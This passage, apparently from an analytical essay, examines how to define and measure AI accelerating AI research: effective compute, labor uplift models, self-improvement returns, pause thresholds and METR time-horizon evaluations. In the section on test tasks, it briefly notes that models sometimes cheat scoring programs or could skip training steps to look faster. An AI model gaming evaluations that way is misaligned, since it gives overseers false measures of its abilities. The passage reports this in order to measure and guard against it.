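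Effective compute is a more concrete measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency gains from better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, defines its growth as how much more computing power an older model's developers would have needed to match a newer model using the algorithms of their own time, with about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. In practice, nobody trains the much larger model with the older algorithms, and no single benchmark can show when two models of very different ability would perform equally well. The survey therefore uses a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

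The survey asked whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, an acceleration factor of 3. Eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI would outdo people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to only 20.5%. Most of the disagreement between the groups was therefore about AI's performance on such projects, which makes it a good subject for a bet between them. Even with this careful definition, some participants seemed to have understood the question differently.

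### The baseline, and how long "now" lasts

METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months. If it now doubles every 3.5 months, the middle of the range in The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), progress is twice as fast as that long-run pace. It is only 1.1 times as fast as in the more recent period, when the time horizon might have doubled every four months.

A milestone also needs to specify the period over which the current rate is measured, because a short period can produce a surprisingly large speedup. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used its own version of ECI to estimate how much faster its models were improving. With the trend split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the split at Opus 4.6, it had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The baseline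 rates were almost the same, so the difference came from the recent period, which in the second calculation covered only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

An early baseline makes acceleration easier to find. Suppose models gained 10 points a year until 2024, 20 a year in 2024 and 2025, and 40 a year now. Progress is now four times as fast as in the early period and twice as fast as in the later one. With the early baseline, the gains from the arrival of reasoning models count as part of the acceleration, although people did most of that work. Using the later baseline avoids this, but progress in that period may already include some help from AI. Anthropic's policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, so applying it requires a judgment about when AI's contribution became significant.

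People who agree on the measure and the baseline still have to choose how to analyze the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. A bet that pays out at 2 should therefore specify the calculation as well as the data.

### What it takes to double the pace

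Effective compute grows because companies train on more computing power and because they find better algorithms. These two gains multiply, so their logarithms add. If logged capability grows at rate c from compute and at rate a from algorithms, the total rate is c + a. Now suppose AI makes algorithms improve k times as fast, while training compute grows as before. Doubling the total rate requires

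c + ka = 2(c + a), so k = 2 + c/a.

For AI progress to double in pace while compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, algorithms have to improve three times as fast (k = 3). For example, suppose a company's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of that growth into one, an 81-fold increase. Compute still contributes a factor of 3, so algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which used to take three years.

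Nobody knows the ratio c/a well. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson cited estimates that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms about 2.5-fold, which makes c/a about 1.5 and k about 3.5. He also counted improvements that companies make after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and guessed that all software improvements together had driven about half of recent progress, which brings k back to 3. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. It adds that much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. If so, compute and algorithms are not separate sources of progress, and the formula is only a rough guide.

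Labor uplift is how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI than without it. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double their results. Economists often describe this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power that reflects its importance and multiplies the resulting terms. If labor L and experiment compute K are equally important, research output is L^0.5 × K^0.5. With the same compute, multiplying output by k therefore requires a labor uplift of k², or 9 if k is 3.

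Cotra uses this reasoning to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers if it has roughly doubled the company's progress. She thinks algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain, then squares that range to get a labor uplift of about 4 to 9.

That uplift would be enough to reach the new pace but not to sustain it. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further one takes more work. In the past, hiring and additional compute made up for this. When research speeds up, the remaining ideas get harder sooner, but the company can't hire much faster than before, so AI must help more and more to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10, which she finds surprisingly consistent with Anthropic staff's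 informal reports of about 12.

A simple calculation shows how uncertain this last step is. Suppose staff and experiment compute had both been growing by 50% a year, just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. If algorithms then improve twice as fast for six months, the necessary uplift grows from 4 to about 6. If they improve three times as fast, it grows from 9 to about 20. Cotra's figure of 10 is well within the overall range of 4 to 20.

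An uplift of 10 also speeds up progress much more than having ten times the staff would, because ten people have to coordinate and rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

The Cobb-Douglas formula optimistically assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula with a parameter for how easily labor can replace compute. Cobb-Douglas is the case where this parameter equals 1. If the parameter is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, even unlimited labor can only double research output. Since k has to be more than 2, no labor uplift could then double overall progress without more compute.

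Most researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time it takes to run experiments would be the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog. Davidson replied in his talk that abundant AI labor could waste less compute, for instance by catching bugs before an experiment starts and stopping it once the answer is clear. METR (2026) describes the effect of better AI systems on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in its model of AI research.

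### One uplift, two verdicts

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt calculates how much faster AI would progress if Mythos Preview had quadrupled the staff's productivity, as they had estimated. He gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, so four times the labor makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which don't speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). On the same assumptions, labor would have to be 5.3 times as productive to double the pace of progress.

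Small differences in assumptions explain why the necessary uplift is 5.3 here and 10 in Cotra's estimate. Lowering the exponent for labor from 0.55 to 0.5 raises the uplift to 6.25. Also lowering algorithms' share of progress from two-thirds to half raises it to 9. The rest of the gap comes from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which Greenblatt leaves out.

Greenblatt is unsure of his exponents and considers a labor exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much faster overall progress would be under each set of assumptions.

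| Algorithms' share of progress | Labor exponent | Speed-up with 4 times the labor | Speed-up with 6 times the labor | Labor uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Two-thirds | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 9 |
| Two-thirds | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 21 |

A company could therefore measure a labor uplift of 4 exactly and still not know whether AI progress had doubled. According to Greenblatt, doubling progress takes an uplift of about 8 in the AI Futures Project's model. Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which implies about 40. A commitment that relies on labor uplift should include the formula for converting it to progress, because otherwise whoever chooses the formula later will decide whether the threshold has been passed.

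The word "progress" can cause a similar problem, because people who agree on every number may still define it differently. Kwa (2026) begins with Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a labor uplift of √8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing else. The estimate hardly changes when he varies how easily coding can replace other work. It falls to around 2 if AI takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing and speeds up low-stakes code the most. Kwa uses Greenblatt's exponents to calculate that an uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and that doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt's figure for doubling progress is 5.3 because he includes progress from larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up in his model. An uplift of 4 would therefore be enough to double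 AI progress by Kwa's definition but not by Greenblatt's.

They could also mean different things by uplift. Greenblatt defines it as the speed multiplier at which a company would be equally happy to keep its current AI tools or have everyone work that many times as fast without AI. Uplift could also mean how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. That usually gives a larger number, because it includes work that people did only because AI made it quick. Greenblatt guessed that the real uplift from Mythos Preview, in his sense, was about 1.55, which his formula converts into progress 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic.

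Experiments can measure uplift more directly, but they need a baseline too. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The 1.8 figure compares one AI model with another, so it can't be used in Greenblatt's formula without adjustment. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5's uplift over working without AI would be about 3.6.

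### How much of the speed-up to credit to AI

A company can improve its models faster for reasons other than AI doing research. When Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. In a statement quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic said it had interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

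It is harder to estimate how much of an acceleration is due to AI when one cause leads to another. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for this lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of roughly 80% to less than half.

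The share of a speedup credited to AI depends partly on how it is calculated. Suppose a company's labor uplift is 4 and it also has four times the experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, its research goes four times as fast, a gain of 3 over the original speed of 1. With AI but no extra compute, research would have gone 2.14 times as fast, so AI seems to account for 38% of the gain. With the extra compute but no AI, it would have gone 1.87 times as fast, so removing AI loses 71% of the gain. If the company bought the compute only because AI had produced so much to test, someone could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. The parties have to choose a rule, because better data wouldn't settle which calculation to use.

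A rule that excludes compute can also leave out a lot of acceleration. Kwa considers a company that increases its compute eightfold over two years while its labor uplift reaches 3.5. Its research would be about 5.1 times as fast, but only a factor of 2 would count as due to AI. That is reasonable for a milestone about AI improving itself. But people who fear that safety work won't keep up have just as much reason to worry about speedups from compute, and should set a separate limit on total speed.

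### A warning at 2 and danger at 3

Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes a policy with two levels. The policy measures software progress, meaning all progress that doesn't come from more compute. The danger threshold is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. At that speed, a company that used to halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year would halve it every four months, an eightfold reduction in a year. Davidson thinks reaching this threshold would probably require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks.

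Davidson wants companies to act earlier, when AI has doubled the pace. The warning sign is three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less, plausibly due to AI. The company would then pause development unless it already had strong protections. These include security that could keep a hostile state from stealing its models, reliable control over its own AI systems, and outside approval for major decisions. If it didn't know whether AI was the cause, it would still pause while it found out. Requiring three years' worth of progress makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger the warning. If AI is very probably the cause, he would accept one year's worth in six months.

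These numbers are for software progress, so they can't be compared directly with a threshold for overall progress. If software and compute contribute equally, tripling the rate of software progress only doubles the rate of overall progress, as derived above. A company that waited for overall progress to double would therefore not act until software progress reached Davidson's danger threshold. His warning sign corresponds to overall progress only 1.5 times as fast as before.

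The warning sign works only if the pace rises gradually. Suppose a new model triples the pace of software progress overnight. An 18-month period would contain three years' worth of progress only after nine months at the new pace (9 + 9 × 3 = 36 months), so the warning sign would appear nine months after the company passed the danger threshold. The six-month version would appear three months after. Such a jump is conceivable, because Forethought estimates that fully automating AI research would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–24, with a median of 8. At the low end of that range, a company could automate all its research without reaching Davidson's danger threshold.

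Davidson therefore adds a test of what a new model can do, which the company would run before progress speeds up. For example, it could give the model ten AI research tasks and argue that if the model can't do five of them by itself, it won't speed up progress much. The test has to make it very unlikely that a model could fail and still triple the pace of progress, but it doesn't have to predict the acceleration factor. If a model passes but the company doubts that it is dangerous, the company could pause, give a few employees access and measure how much faster they work. If the company then decides to go ahead, it would review that decision monthly for six months.

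An easy test will catch a sudden jump but also produce false alarms. In METR's survey, both groups of forecasters thought that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would be little evidence that a threefold acceleration was coming, since many already expected AI to beat people at such tasks by 2027. Davidson accepts that companies will start with easy tasks and replace them with harder ones as models come close to passing. But a company could always find a reason to replace a test that was about to stop its work. The policy would need to specify who approves a harder test and keep the old one in force until they do.

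## Milestones for improvement that sustains itself

The strongest milestone requires each gain in AI to speed up research enough to more than offset the extra difficulty of the next gain, so that progress keeps accelerating even if a company adds no chips or staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration. A company that tripled the pace of its software progress would not meet this milestone if it then slowed down again as the remaining ideas got harder to find.

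The milestone is worth fixing in advance because skeptics and worriers expect different results. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes what each group expects once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. Some worriers expect AI that improves itself to become unfathomably superhuman within months. Others think self-improvement also needs automated factories and chip production, and would take years. She suspects most skeptics expect research to go modestly faster, or AI to be necessary just to keep up the old pace.

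### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate when improvement sustains itself with a toy model in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At first the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Each doubling takes more work than the last in both cases, but progress speeds up if that work less than doubles each time, because the number of AIs doubles.

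The quantity r measures this. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done in the field so far. One doubling of efficiency therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since twice as many AIs are now doing the research,

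time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, take about six months at r = 1.2 and about two years at r = 0.8.

The formula assumes that ten AIs working for a month achieve as much as one working for ten months, and that r stays constant. But r must fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

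A value of r below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, AI software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They consider that roughly similar to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems in 2025, including gains from better and more plentiful chips.

### Estimates of r

Forecasters can estimate r before AI does all the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's estimates for several fields. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates for three subfields of AI. The last column applies the formula above to the central estimates.

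| Field | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.89 to 0.72 |

Most of these figures are above 1. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if AI research were fully automated, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress.

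The estimates are weak, though. The one for computer vision measures research effort by counting people who published papers in the field, and it measures how efficiently systems train, while the toy model depends on how efficiently they run. The chess programs and logic solvers use methods quite unlike today's AI. Researchers in every field also had increasing computing power, which may have produced some of the gains attributed to their work. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, but it depends partly on adjustments for improvements missing from the data, and the size of those adjustments is guesswork.

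Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to using any single number. If only the total amount of research labor mattered, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, which determines how much research AI can do on a given stock of chips, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Progress sustains itself only if the returns on both exceed 1, because more copies of an AI don't help with tasks none of them can do, and an AI that can do more tasks doesn't help much if there are too few copies to do them.

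Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and the return on efficiency at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. If efficiency limits progress, a return of 1.07 means that each doubling takes 0.96 times as long as the last, but a return of 0.45 gives 2.3 times and a return of 2.52 gives 0.66. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. Explosions occur in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

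### Testing the loop before AI does all the research

Today's AI does only part of the research, so an r above 1 doesn't yet mean that progress sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into three steps. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. Acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities, the first of which is r, multiply to more than 1. If AI did all the research and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubled research effort, the other two would multiply to 1, and the condition would again be r > 1.

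In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 were accurate, it would be only 9% per point when spread over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

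The conclusion depends heavily on the efficiency figure. Their survey of the evidence also includes an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the requirement to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Other errors could have the opposite effect. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it applies to staff, who are only one part of research effort. In a note for METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

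The model also assumes that research effort has the same effect whether it comes from people or AI, and that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more training compute. Its elasticities can change, so the loop might sustain itself only for a while, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if AI can improve only the steps that make up half the cost of training, then by Amdahl's law the total cost can't fall below half its original level. Cunningham and colleagues also point to an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human labor kept producing improvements for much longer.

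### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. The reproduction number for AI research is

R = χa/σ,

where a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. For example, suppose a gain could make research 10% more productive, half of that reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 4% harder. R is then 5/4, or 1.25, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If only 30% of the benefit reached the next model, R would be 0.75 and the gains would fade.

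Burtsev's model describes capability with a single number and assumes that a, χ and σ change slowly. On those assumptions, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R. A company could therefore improve its models very fast with R below 1, or make ordinary-looking progress with R above 1. With R = 1.25 and two development cycles a year, an extra gain could grow by at most 56% in a year, however much research the company did in each cycle.

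R can also fall below 1 again as ideas run out, and it can be higher for an industry than for any company in it. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.8 alone and gains 0.3 from the other's work through papers, software and staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, but neither would meet a criterion that applied only to single companies. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose the values in the paper's scenarios for illustration.

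### Whether experiments would hold AI back

If every useful experiment had to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that the two replace each other easily. The estimated parameter was 2.58, and any value above 1 leaves room for an explosion. The paper then measured research by the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than salaries, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable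 from zero, the value at which extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

Both results rely on poor data. The paper assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The assumption is especially damaging to the second result because it fixes the number of large experiments a company could run.

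Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But if the largest models grow as fast as the compute needed per experiment falls, a company can run no more experiments near that size than before. The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments will remain informative as the largest models improve. A company could test this by recording which ideas its researchers expect to work at full scale, then counting how many do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each.

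### Telling compounding from a single jump

Two hypothetical companies each double their software efficiency every 180 days. Each then hands its research to AI and completes the next doubling in 90 days. The table shows how long each later doubling takes if their chips stay the same.

| Doubling after the handover | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90 days | 90 days |
| Second | 80 days | 107 days |
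| Third | 71 days | 127 days |
| Fourth | 64 days | 151 days |
| Fifth | 57 days | 180 days |

Both companies have doubled their pace, so both meet a milestone based on speed alone. But in the company with r = 0.8, progress slows until the fifth doubling takes as long as doublings did before the handover. If measurements can be off by 20% either way, the second doubling could appear to take 86 to 128 days in that company and 64 to 96 in the other. These ranges overlap, so the second doubling might not be enough to distinguish the companies. The third would be enough, but it ends almost eleven months after the handover in the company with r = 0.8 and eight months after it in the other.

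Three doublings that keep getting shorter would therefore be reasonable evidence of compounding if the companies didn't add chips, but in practice they will. If the company with r = 0.8 increased its research compute by 30% during each doubling, each would take about 0.91 times as long as the last (1.19 ÷ 1.3) instead of 1.19 times, and r would appear to be above 1. The resolver could correct for this by multiplying 0.91 by 1.3, which gives 1.19 again. This correction requires figures for the company's spending on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardized reports that would include such figures.

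A growth spurt could also produce three shorter doublings before it ended, so skeptics might ask to see more. But waiting is risky if r is high. If r were 3 and the first doubling took 90 days, the third would end on about day 182, and the formula would reach infinity on about day 243. Physical limits would slow progress before then, but the company would still have very little time to act on the result.

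## What tests, staff surveys and internal data can show

To decide whether any of these milestones has been met, a resolver can test the models, survey the staff who use them, or look at the company's records. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests. The records come closest to showing whether AI is improving itself, but outsiders see very little of them.

### How a test task works

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same AI research task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The score is the original running time divided by the new one, so cutting a 60-minute run to 20 minutes scores 3. The new code must also pass the same correctness checks as the old code. Without these checks, Claude could get a better time by skipping part of the training.

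To combine many tasks into a time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt them with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. METR then runs the model six times on each task. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program, and reviewers correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

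probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 16 hours and b is 0.9, the model should succeed 78% of the time on four-hour tasks and 22% of the time on 64-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate may do much better on some tasks than on others. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the code might finish a "16-hour" task much sooner.

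### METR's results in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

METR also tested judgment, the ability skeptics most often think AI lacks. Its staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A criterion set in advance would therefore have shown a lot of progress if it used the ratings, but none if it required METR to use an AI's design. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

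METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't say much about how fast models are improving at them. METR's Matt Putz says such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The most precise results therefore describe abilities that skeptics already accept.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January and doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but these were still only 31 of the 228 tasks. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

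The new tasks leave more room, but timing people on them is expensive. Having three people attempt a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of skilled work, and some may give up. According to Faisal, most of the human times for the new collection are estimates.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the times people took on tasks affect the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a bet on when the horizon will reach 100 hours could therefore be off by a little over four months in either direction. A bet on the doubling time would be safer, though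 the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent an equal gain in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon still doubles as often as it did on short tasks, underlying ability may be growing faster than before.

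A criterion also has to specify the set of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to the unusual machine-learning problems of the WeirdML benchmark and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, compared with 12 on METR's tasks. The margins of error overlap, but a bet that paid out at 24 hours would have been won in February on the WeirdML tasks and still open on METR's. Cotra's guess of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, made before METR published any results for its new tasks, has a similar problem. If those tasks count, she looks likely to be wrong, because going from 27 hours to 100 would take about seven months at the current pace.

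A model can also pass a test without doing useful work. One of METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. OpenAI's internal data also show lower success than the time horizons suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. On the example curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 88% of three-hour tasks.

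Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. Comparing these figures with METR's time horizons isn't entirely fair, because an employee's request may be vague, and a person may step in to change the goal when the agent has made no mistake. The 46% was double the figure for March. A bet on OpenAI's data should specify whether the level or the trend matters, since skeptics can cite the first and worriers the second.

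AI agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. If researchers gave agents more monitoring and less coding, their average success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

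Outside evaluators are starting to rely on what companies tell them. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks and was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based the first judgment mainly on one task, which involved speeding up the training of a small model, and on a questionnaire and interview with Anthropic's staff.

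### Fifty-two times faster

On Anthropic's training-speed task, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52x by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Suppose a skeptic and a worrier had agreed in May 2025 to watch for the day when AI beat a skilled researcher at making AI training faster. Their criterion would have been precise and easy to check. Claude would have met it by a wide margin, but the two would probably still disagree about whether AI systems were improving themselves.

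The size of the speed-up depends mostly on how slow the original code was. A 60-minute run can drop to 70 seconds only if nearly all of the original time was wasted. A company's engineers have already tuned the code that trains its main models. If only a fifth of that code's running time is wasted, even a perfect optimizer could make it only 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up, and considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with a person.

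Even those comparisons depend on how the speed-up is measured. Mythos Preview's speed-up of 52 is 13 times as large as the researcher's speed-up of 4. But it amounts to halving the running time 5.7 times, which is less than three times the researcher's two halvings. The human figure is also for at most a day's work, and a person with a month might get much further.

The result is strong evidence for the narrower claim that Claude beats skilled people at optimizing code when someone else has set the target and written the checks. A criterion that addressed the dispute more directly would measure how much computing power Claude's changes to the company's current training code save in training the next model.

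Anthropic has also tried to test how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%.

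Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If half the moments were bad choices and half were good, a model that won 64% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones would win 42% overall. Whoever chose the mixture could therefore decide whether the test showed AI to have better judgment than researchers. A random sample of moments, drawn before anyone knew how the sessions ended, would be a fairer test.

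### Asking the staff

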